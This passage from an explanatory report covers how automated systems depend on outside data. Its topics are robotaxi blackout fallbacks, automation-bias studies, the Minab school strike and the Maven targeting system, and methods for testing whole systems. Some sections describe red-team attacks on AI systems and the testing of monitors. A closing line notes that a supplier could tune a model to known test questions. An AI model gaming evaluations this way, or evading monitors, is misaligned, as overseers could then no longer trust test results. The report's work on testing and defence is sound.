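This replaces thousands of requests with one message, but the message is also an outside source. If someone marks the wrong area, or leaves the mark in place after the power returns, a car that mistakes a working light for a dark one may proceed without sending a request. The mark should expire automatically, and it should affect a car only when the car's own camera also shows a dark light. A car that loses its connection before the message arrives still needs a local rule.

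Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require autonomous-vehicle companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message (Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). A later state law, SB 1246, allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, and requires stronger operator support from 2028 (IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026)).

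An early version of that bill would have required one remote worker for every three cars. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that the ratio ignored how often cars request help. The objection is reasonable, but staffing for the average number of requests would also have failed in the blackout. A later version, summarised by CalMatters, instead required enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions. To estimate that maximum, companies must consider what could make most of the fleet request help at once.

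Waymo can also act before a source fails. When a storm approached in November 2026, it reduced its fleet and then paused service at about 11 am (The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams. Reducing the fleet meant fewer cars could get stuck, but the storm didn't test the changes for dark traffic lights.

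### Keeping local skill in training

A system that learned its task with a reliable cue may have little local capability to fall back on. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors on examples. If the cue nearly always gives the right answer, relying on it already keeps those errors small, so training does little to teach the network the harder task of interpreting its own sensor data.

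The mathematics model that Zhou and colleagues trained alongside a reliable peer scored only 5% when its peers were wrong, which shows how large the effect can be. Peers would have to be right about 88% of the time for that training to beat training without peers. The model was still receiving wrong answers from its peers, so the fall to 5% may reflect misplaced trust as well as lost skill. Testing the model with no peers would show how much skill it had lost.

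Developers can counter this by removing the cue from some training examples, so that the network has to solve them without it. They should also give the network a separate signal that the cue is missing. If a missing fire report looks the same as a report of no fires, the network may learn to treat missing reports as evidence of safety.

Training a network with some cues removed can lower its accuracy when the cue is available. In a hypothetical example, a network trained with every cue present is right 95% of the time with the cue and 40% without it, while one trained with a fifth of the cues removed is right 93.5% and 78% of the time. Removing cues during training lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points when the cue is available and raises it by 38 when the cue is missing, so it improves average accuracy if the cue is missing more than about 4% of the time. If errors during an outage are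 especially harmful, it is worthwhile for rarer outages too.

To teach a network to resist false cues, developers have to corrupt some of the cues in training, because removing cues doesn't teach this. For example, suppose the ferry's computer learns fixed weights for the distances given by the station and by the ferry's own sensor, choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error. The corrupted readings in the table are typically wrong by 50 metres, in either direction.

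| Station readings corrupted in training | Weight learned for the station | Typical error with a good reading | Typical error with a corrupted reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 2.0 m | 48 m |
| 1% | 78% | 2.7 m | 39 m |
| 10% | 28% | 7.2 m | 16 m |

With 10% of readings corrupted, the ferry's error on bad readings falls by two-thirds, but its error on good ones more than triples. A neural network could do better by learning to give the station less weight only when the two distances disagree. It would then act as a gate, which is weak against small or gradual errors, so the training should include slow drift, delays and errors that several sources share, as well as random noise.

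Regular drills can show whether a system can still operate without an outside source after software updates. A developer can disconnect the source in a simulator after each update and compare the results with the previous version's. SFMTA wants regulators to make companies test their emergency plans with city agencies, first on paper and, where an agency asks, on the road. These drills need to be large enough to overload the people and equipment the fallback relies on. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller outages, so a drill with a few cars would probably have gone well.

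## Using people to catch wrong outside data

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its remote staff could answer them. But even a person with plenty of time can miss a wrong cue, especially if they see only the data the machine used.

Suppose a city plans to demolish 1,000 buildings that its property register lists as empty, but people now live in 20 of them. Software draws up the demolition list from the register, and three officials must approve each entry. If all three check the list against the register, it will match, and they will approve the demolition of all 20 homes. If each official instead uses a different recent source that reveals half of the occupied buildings, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only two or three homes on average.

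People who check the software's output against the same data it used can still catch some errors. An official with the register open may notice that the software has misread an address. But the official can't find an error that was already in the register this way, and if three people sign off on the wrong entry, it will look as if it has been carefully checked.

### Following a wrong cue

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, estimated how reliable an aid has to be before it helps the person using it. They combined 35 results from 20 studies of people working with aids that sometimes made mistakes. Below about 70% reliability, the break-even point, people did worse with an aid than without one. That figure comes from a line fitted to many different tasks, so designers shouldn't treat it as a pass mark. Reliability also mattered more when people had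 a heavy workload, which suggests that busy people depended on the aid even when it was poor.

Over-trust causes two kinds of error, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They had 80 students do a simulated flying task with accurate gauges, and gave half the students an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

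Professionals make the same errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong, making those 40 70% reliable. The last column below combines the two results in that 70:30 ratio.

| Radiologists | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion | Average at 70% reliability |
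|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

Experienced radiologists were about as accurate as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was correct, but more than twice as accurate when it was wrong. An inexperienced radiologist who scores more than 62% alone would be more accurate without this aid.

People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group got correct advice on every case and scored 85%. The other got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored 73%. If the whole difference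 came from those three cases, the second group scored about 24 percentage points lower on them.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but wrong advice led them to abandon correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure didn't raise that rate, though it appeared to make the resulting errors more severe.

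### Ignoring a correct cue

When real events are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is good, as happens with a lookout camera that scans without cues. People who learn this from experience may stop responding to alarms, as some pilots reportedly have after false terrain warnings.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared false alarms with missed failures in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Thirty-two students tracked a target while watching for system failures with the help of an alarm. Frequent false alarms hurt their performance more than frequent misses did. False alarms made the students slower to trust the alarm both when it sounded and when it was silent, whereas misses mainly affected their trust in its silence. Making an alarm sensitive enough to catch every failure may therefore reduce the number that people detect.

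People can also give a cue too little weight without ever having had a false alarm from it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray.

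### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The United States hasn't publicly accepted responsibility. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), in which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review describe a US targeting error.

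Sources differ on how many people the school strike killed. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports both Amnesty International's count of 156 people, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, gives at least 168 as the total number killed, the same figure that Iranian state media gives for children alone.

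An old US intelligence record reportedly classified the site as a military compound, which it once was. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. Staff reportedly reviewed the building several more times without updating that database.

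The record then went into Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data inputs for military planners. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's model Claude and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too much on its AI. Some expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information.

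People still reviewed the target after that. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high from stage to stage. The reviewers were like the officials who compare the demolition list with the register, because each stage started from the same wrong label.

Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a claim by CNN's sources that the target-development platform did display alerts to re-verify old records, and that commanders set them aside. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that they did so for "expediency". Bloomberg's account suggests that staff waited for a warning that never came, while CNN's suggests that commanders saw warnings and went ahead. Both could be true if the alerts appeared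 in one system and the staff were looking at another, but nobody has publicly established that.

### Denials and open questions

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs the targeting database, did not directly address the mislabelled site and said that its analysts draw on all intelligence sources. A senior administration official said that the United States doesn't target civilians. President Trump first blamed Iran, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but that there might never be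 a conclusive report.

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the military's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. UN investigators found that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, according to the Los Angeles Times. They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

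These views are compatible with a smaller role for AI. Years before the strike, people created the wrong label and failed to correct it. Maven may still have contributed by moving the label through the process faster than people could question it, and by making some of them think it had already been checked.

Public sources don't show why staff expected Maven to flag old data, or whether Maven showed them the record's age. According to The Decoder, it is also unclear whether Central Command ordered an optional review of the intelligence behind its targets. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon had still not released its review of the strike and meant to wait until after the elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

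Many of the articles also share sources. Aydogan and Straight Arrow News relay CNN's account of the alerts, and The Decoder and The New Indian Express relay Bloomberg's reporting. CNN and Bloomberg each report the unlinked note from their own sources, which makes it one of the better-supported findings, but those sources are unnamed and may overlap.

### Showing the age and origin of a record

One date isn't enough to show whether a record is stale. The Los Angeles Times cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, were newer than the label, and should already have shown the walls and the football pitch. A "last reviewed" date could have been even more misleading, because staff had reviewed the building several times without correcting the label.

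A reviewer therefore needs to see when someone last collected new evidence, as well as when someone last opened the file. For one of the buildings on the demolition list, the display could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Status | Empty |
| Evidence for the status | Inspector's visit, March 2017 |
| New evidence since then | None |
| Reviews since then | Three, all based on the 2017 visit |
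| Conflicting information | Water company opened an account in 2021 |
| Person who must verify | A named housing inspector |

The fifth row requires the city to connect its databases. Showing the age of the Minab record would have revealed a risk, but a reviewer could have learned what had changed only from the analyst's note.

People also easily dismiss warnings about a record's age when most records carry one. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence for the opening strikes was more than ten years old. For irreversible decisions, software should block an expired entry until someone adds new evidence, and record the name of anyone who overrides the block. If staff override it every day, the organisation is using more old records than it can verify, and redesigning the warning won't fix that.

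### Giving someone a separate source and enough time

Each entry needs a named person who must verify it, or every reviewer can assume another has done so. At Minab, staff reportedly expected the software to find stale data, while its maker said this wasn't the software's job. The person also needs a source the software didn't use. For a building, that could be a visit, a recent photograph or a call to the school authority. Reviewers should record their own judgement from that source before they see the software's, since the experiments show how often a wrong suggestion changes an answer.

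Human Rights Watch (2026) says that US forces had strengthened such checks in recent years by using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that targets were lawful. Before the strike, the Pentagon cut most of the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, and that it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. A larger team working only from the targeting database might also have missed the school.

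The system should act no faster than people can check the buildings. If five inspectors each visit six buildings a day, the city needs 34 working days to visit all 1,000, even if the system draws up the list in minutes instead of hours. If the city allows only a week, the inspectors can visit 150 buildings, and on average 17 of the 20 occupied homes will get no visit. The city can either limit demolition to the buildings that inspectors have cleared or hire more inspectors.

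When the inspectors can't visit every building, they should start with those where a mistake would do most harm and where the evidence is oldest. Before the strikes on Iran, analysts reportedly updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and fixed ones later. That order makes sense for tracking things that move, but a building can change from a barracks to a school over ten years without moving.

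### Using more AI to check the data

The reported response to Minab includes more AI. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir had added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These had already caught some anomalies, the person said. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays later Bloomberg reporting, describes dozens of changes, including more use of public information and stricter human review before strikes. Some targeting experts also want automatic comparisons with public sites such as Google Maps.

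Comparing a record with public information is a real improvement because it uses evidence from outside the military database. The school operated openly, so a public source might well have revealed it. Asking AI to reread the same file is a much weaker check. The AI could notice that a photograph contradicts a label, but it couldn't tell that the label was out of date if the file contained nothing newer.

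Public sources can also be out of date, and anyone who can edit one may plant a false entry. If the sources conflict, the process should therefore stop until a person has investigated, rather than let the software choose. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can't correct the authoritative database, so someone has to change the record there or the same error can return in the next list.

Whether such a check makes people safer depends on what it replaces. Suppose software compares the city's register with recent aerial photographs. It flags 16 of the 20 occupied buildings and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 empty ones. Inspectors can visit the 65 flagged buildings in just over two days, instead of taking 34 days to visit all 1,000, but the four occupied homes the software missed stay on the list. If inspectors visited every building and recognised 90% of the occupied ones, only two would remain.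 Using both checks on every building would leave fewer than one on average, if their misses were independent.

The claim that Maven's new functions have caught some anomalies doesn't show how many they missed or how many flags were false. The functions may also increase over-trust, because some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data before it had them, and now have more reason to read the absence of a flag as approval. The screen should list the sources the software compared and the age of each, and mark the entry "unverified" until the named person has checked it.

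## Testing the whole system and judging the result

A ferry's gate for outside data, its fallback rule and its speed limit can each pass their own tests and still fail in combination. For example, the gate may correctly reject a false distance from the shore station, but the ferry may then fall back on a sensor that doesn't work in the fog. To find such failures, testers have to combine faults in the outside source with faults in the ferry's own sensors.

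### Eighteen combinations

An outside source can be correct, noisy, late, absent, false, or falsified by an attacker who adapts to the defence. Local sensing can be good, degraded or blind. Together these give 18 combinations. The table shows the safe response that a ferry's designers might write down for each one before testing. In the middle column, fog limits the ferry's sensor to 60 metres. All the ferry figures here are illustrative.

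| State of the shore station | Ferry's sensor good | Sensor limited by fog | Sensor dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Docks at normal speed | Docks slowly | Waits offshore |
| Noisy | Docks at normal speed | Docks slowly | Waits offshore |
| Late | Drops old readings, docks on its own sensor | Waits for fresh readings | Waits offshore |
| Absent | Docks on its own sensor | Waits offshore | Waits offshore |
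| False | Rejects readings, docks on its own sensor | Stops short of the dock | Waits offshore |
| False and adaptive | Docks on its own sensor or stops | Stops short of the dock | Waits offshore |

The last column still needs testing, because the ferry has to detect that its sensor has failed. A frozen sensor may keep repeating its last distance reading, and when the station's information is correct, everything else looks normal.

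The four-condition test measures how a cue changes one answer. A test of the whole system also has to cover what happens over time, and could follow this procedure:

1. Fix the versions of the software, the model and the source, and write down the conditions in which people will use the system.
2. Write the expected response and a pass mark for every combination.
3. Test each component alone.
4. Connect the components and run all 18 combinations in a simulator. Start each run with a correct source, change its state at a random moment, and restore it before the end.
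5. Repeat the worst combinations and a few ordinary ones on real equipment.
6. Give a separate team a fixed amount of time to make the system fail.
7. Compare each combination with its own pass mark.

The mid-run change matters because a ferry may behave perfectly when it sets out without a station signal, yet not have room to stop if it loses the signal at full speed near the dock.

### Components first, then the whole

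Component tests take little effort and help locate a fault, but they don't show its effect on the whole system, because later stages can absorb or amplify it. A car that brakes only after several bad frames won't brake for a single one. But in the simulated attacks on shared perception, a half-metre shift was enough to cause hard braking.

A European project called COURAGEOUS developed a method for testing drone-detection systems that covers both levels. *Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), from the European standards body CEN, describes the method. Testers treat the product as a black box, so they record what it reports about each drone, not its internal signals. They score three components: detection, tracking and identification.

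*An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions* (Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues, 2024) describes how to score systems that detect, track and identify drones. Detection measures include the position error and the delay before the first detection. Tracking measures include *completeness*, the share of the flight during which the system has a track, and *continuity*, the number of separate tracks it produces for one drone. Identification measures include missed and false alarms. Testers convert each measure to a score between 0 and 1, and the buyer chooses each score's weight in the total.

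A hypothetical example shows why the whole system needs its own test. A drone flies over a prison for 100 seconds. The system tracks it for 70 seconds, in five separate 14-second pieces, but its classifier needs 15 seconds of unbroken track to tell a drone from a bird. The classifier may recognise every drone when tested alone on complete tracks, but here it never raises an alarm because every piece is too short. If the same 70 seconds came in two 35-second pieces, it could raise an alarm during each.

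A weighted total can hide the complete failure of one component. A system that scores 0.9 for detection, 0.8 for tracking and 0 for identification still gets a total of 0.68 if the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%. A buyer should set a minimum score for each component as well as for the total.

In *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), researchers first checked their scoring in a simulator, using a simple detection model whose abilities they knew. They then ran trials in Greece, Belgium and Spain with drones that carried GPS loggers to record their true paths. Most flights followed planned routes, but police units also flew freely to produce more erratic movements. CEN adds runs with no drone, to count false alarms, and logs of the weather and radio signals. Radars can interfere with each other, so they have to be tested at different times, and without these logs a buyer couldn't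 tell whether a radar did worse because of the weather.

Anyone who adapts the method to test jamming or spoofing would need a separate reference, such as surveyed cameras with their own clock. The loggers get their positions from satellites, and the common clock may get its time from them too, so a false satellite signal could corrupt both the system under test and the record of what really happened.

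Mohamoud and colleagues processed output from more than 20 commercial systems, but agreements with the companies keep the results confidential. Borghgraef, Vandewal and De Cubber (2024) say in *COURAGEOUS* that they ran their trial on a maritime border to evaluate the test method rather than to rank products. The published work therefore shows that the method can be carried out, but not how well any product performed or whether a good score predicts good performance in service.

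### How many runs are enough

If a combination fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 5%, so a tester who sees no failure in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testing all 18 combinations this way takes 5,400 runs. Splitting 300 runs among the 18 would leave about 17 for each, and 17 runs without a failure would only show, with the same confidence, that a combination's failure rate is below about 16%.

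A rule that allows no failures can reject good systems. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 0.1% in every combination, a tenth of the allowed rate. Its chance of completing 5,400 runs without a failure is still less than 1%. Testers can allow a few failures and keep the same confidence if they do more runs.

| Failures allowed per combination | Runs per combination | Total runs | Chance that this good system passes |
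|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 5,400 | under 1% |
| 2 | 628 | 11,304 | 62% |
| 4 | 913 | 16,434 | 96% |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they add runs only after seeing a failure, the 95% no longer holds. If all 18 combinations must pass, testers don't need to adjust further for the number of combinations, because a system with one bad combination will pass that combination's test at most 5% of the time.

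The runs also have to be independent. Ten dockings on the same foggy morning share the weather, the tide and the dirt on the sensor. If 300 runs come from 30 such mornings, and each morning's conditions determine the outcome, they count as only 30 runs and support the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

Running 5,400 real dockings at ten a day would take about a year and a half, so testers have to do most of them in a simulator. They are then measuring the simulated ferry's failure rate, which may differ from the real ferry's. Repeating some combinations on the water can reveal large differences between the two, but a few dozen real dockings can't confirm a failure rate of 1%.

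### An attacker who searches for the failure

These statistics apply to faults that occur at random. In the adaptive row of the matrix, 300 clean runs show only that those 300 attacks failed.

Suppose the ferry fails only when a false distance starts at a particular moment and grows at a particular rate, a combination that occurs in one random test in 2,000. A set of 300 random tests will miss this failure 86% of the time. An attacker who has a copy of the software and tries 5,000 variations will find it 92% of the time and can then cause it at every docking, so a failure rate of 0.05% in random tests becomes nearly 100% under attack. The attack on Baidu's positioning software showed a similar gap between random and chosen false positions.

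For adversarial tests, a report should therefore describe the attacker and the best attack found instead of giving a failure rate.

| What to report | Example for the ferry |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Had the software and knew the gate's limit |
| Access | Could alter the station's readings but not the ferry's sensor |
| Attempts | 5,000 in a simulator and 20 on the water, over three weeks |
| Best result | Position estimate wrong by 45 m before fallback, no collision |
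| Best result over time | 12 m after 100 attempts, 31 m after 1,000, 45 m after 5,000 |

In this example, the attacks were still improving when the team ran out of time, so an attacker with another month would probably do better than 45 metres. If the best result had stayed at 31 metres from the thousandth attempt onwards, the designers would have better evidence that they had found the worst case, though someone with a new idea could still find a stronger attack.

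The result of a test can depend on how much knowledge and access the attacker is assumed to have. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, found that existing research considered attacks that need unimpeded access to the model. The committee thought such attacks unlikely to be practical against a system with ordinary security, but warned that an attack developed on an accessible model can work on a protected one. Testers can cover both cases by giving one attack team only a similar model and another team full knowledge and access.

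The committee also found that standard research datasets were inadequate for simulating attacks in real operations, and that defences built against known attacks did not work against new ones. The attacking team should therefore use some methods that the developers haven't seen. The committee advised testing monitors, the software that checks a model for poor performance, by making the model fail on purpose and seeing whether the monitor detects it. If a monitor has never raised an alarm, the model may have performed well, or the monitor may not work.

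### What DARPA is testing

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called SABER that tries to attack AI systems in the settings where people will use them. According to DARPA's *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested such attacks under well-controlled conditions, so the security risks of AI on a battlefield remain largely unknown.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out the plan as the programme's manager. It has two exercises of nine months, each with four experiments. In the first, a *red team*, people who play the attacker, tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second it tries to make a drone fail its mission. The red team may combine physical changes, cyberattacks, radio interference and attacks on the AI itself. Its score is

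*R* = 1 / (θ_P *P* + θ_T *T* + θ_C *C*)

where *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the three weights θ (theta) add up to one. The score rises as attacks become more damaging, faster or cheaper.

Including time and cost makes sense because a cheap attack is more likely to happen, but the combined score doesn't show which of the three has changed. Suppose a red team slows a delivery robot from 2 metres a second to 1.2, so *P* is 0.6. With *T* at 0.5, *C* at 0.4 and equal weights, *R* is 2. If the team later causes the same slowdown with *T* and *C* both at 0.3, *R* rises to 2.5. That 25% increase would exceed the programme's 20% target for the third experiment, although the attack does no more harm than before. For the drone, Bastian lists the mission failure rate as the measure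 under attack, which would make *R* fall as attacks improved, so the formula works only if testers use the success rate instead.

The programme is also limited to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things, and excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Its results will therefore be of little use for judging how chatbots handle false documents.

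Most of the known progress is contract awards. BidPulsar, a site that copies federal notices, lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin dated 1 February 2026. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. These announcements describe future work and give no test results. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the first exercise follows four months of planning. If planning began with the February awards, that exercise would run from about June 2026 to early 2027.

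### Standards and guidance

Few of the relevant documents are finished testing standards. The table's first four rows concern drone detection and draw on CEN and *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems*.

| Document | Subject | Status and date |
|---|---|---|
| CEN's CWA 18150 | Test method for drone detection | Workshop agreement, October 2024, expressly not an official standard |
| EUROCAE's ED-286 and ED-322 | Drone detection around airports | Published by October 2024 |
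| ISO 16746 and 16747 | Guidance for users and makers of counter-drone equipment | Committee drafts in May 2025 |
| Germany's DIN 5452-9 | Drone detection, with conformance tests to be added | In preparation in May 2025 |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons, including tests that allow for enemy action | Issued January 2023 |
| FAA guide to satellite-navigation interference | Effects on aircraft systems | Heavily revised March 2026 |

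Testers can use the functions named in the FAA's guide as a list of outputs to watch when they feed an aircraft false signals, though the guide isn't a test plan. Most tests of data sharing between vehicles rely on simulations and recordings, so a buyer may have to require road tests in the contract.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

Designers and buyers should agree on the criteria before they see any results. For the ferry, they could use these:

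| Criterion | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Gain with a correct cue | Completes at least 30 more of every 100 dockings in fog than it would without the station |
| Loss with a false cue | At most 1 more unsafe docking in 100 than without the station |
| Time to detect | 5 seconds for a sudden jump, and before the error reaches 50 m for a slow drift |
| Time to reach fallback | 50 seconds from detection to a speed of 3.5 m/s |
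| Performance after the source returns | Normal service within 3 minutes, and no false reading accepted during the trial period |

The first criterion is necessary because a ferry that ignored the station completely would pass the second. The limit for the slow drift is on error rather than time, because a drift of a few centimetres a minute can go unnoticed for an hour without doing harm.

The time a ferry takes to detect a false reading and the time it takes to slow down can each seem reasonable, yet together let it travel too far. At its normal speed of about 8 metres a second, the ferry travels some 40 metres in the five seconds before it detects a jump. Slowing to 3.5 metres a second at its usual rate takes about another 290 metres. The ferry therefore needs about 330 metres of clear water after a false reading begins, so it would fail in a harbour with a sharp turn 200 metres out, even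 though both times are within their limits. Regulators have also started to set time limits, as California did for clearing self-driving cars from emergency zones.

The average can also be good even when one combination is dangerous. Suppose the buyer requires at least 99.5% of dockings to be safe overall and at least 98% in every combination. For brevity, the table shows only six of the 18 combinations.

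| Station | Ferry's sensor | Share of dockings | Safe dockings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 88% | 99.9% |
| Correct | Fog | 9% | 99.5% |
| Absent | Good | 1.8% | 99.8% |
| Absent | Fog | 0.9% | 99% |
| False | Good | 0.2% | 99% |
| False | Fog | 0.1% | 60% |

When each combination is weighted by how often it occurs, 99.8% of dockings are safe, so the ferry passes on average. But when the station gives false information in fog, four dockings in ten are unsafe. This combination is so rare that even if every docking in it ended in a collision, the overall figure would still be about 99.75%.

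The ferry should fail the test. The 0.1% share covers only accidental faults, and an attacker could make it much larger by waiting for fog. If the ferry's other results support service in clear weather, the operator could still use the system, keeping the ferry in port on foggy days, and test again after the designers have changed how it approaches in fog.

### Watching the system in service

A system that passed its tests can get worse without anyone changing it. National Academies gives as examples dirt building up on a sensor and landscapes slowly changing in satellite images. Operators can watch for this by tracking how much the source and the local sensor disagree. The ferry's gate already scores each disagreement, and the scores should average 1. With one score per docking, the average over 200 dockings should stay between about 0.7 and 1.3. A rise above that range means the station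 or the sensor has become less accurate. A fall below it is also worth investigating, because two sources that suddenly agree too well may have started to share an origin.

A second useful figure is the share of decisions that depend on one source. Operators can calculate it by replaying the logs without that source and counting how often the system would have acted differently. If removing the station changes 12% of dockings in one year and 35% in the next, the ferry has become more dependent on it, perhaps because crews have stopped cleaning the sensor. This greater dependence might not affect the number of misses and false alarms until the station fails.

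Outage drills test the fallback directly. The operator switches off the source in clear weather, with a crew ready to take over, and times the response. Monthly drills are worth doing because they can find a fallback that no longer works at all, such as a backup sensor that someone unplugged. They can't establish a low failure rate, since twelve successes in a year support only a rate below about 22%.

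### When a supplier changes something

The National Academies point out that an update to a sensor's software can shift the data it produces, even if the update improves the sensor. The people who run the system therefore need to know which tests each change requires.

| Change by a supplier | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New version of an AI model | Its component tests, then all 18 combinations |
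| Readings every five seconds instead of every second | The late and absent states, and the time to detect |
| Two feeds now use the same original data | The false state, with both feeds wrong in the same way |
| New map or coordinate system | The correct state, checked against surveyed landmarks |
| Cheaper local sensor | Every combination with degraded or blind sensing |
| New gate or other defence | The adversarial test, by a team that knows about the change |

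A contract can require the supplier to announce such changes, but some suppliers will forget, and others won't know that their own supplier has changed something. The operator can catch many of these cases by running a fixed set of tests every night, such as 200 recorded dockings with known outcomes or, for an outside model, 200 questions with known answers. If more results change overnight than in an ordinary week, the operator should put the system into fallback or restrict its use until someone finds out why. The operator should replace some of the questions from time to time, because a supplier who has seen them could tune the model to answer them.
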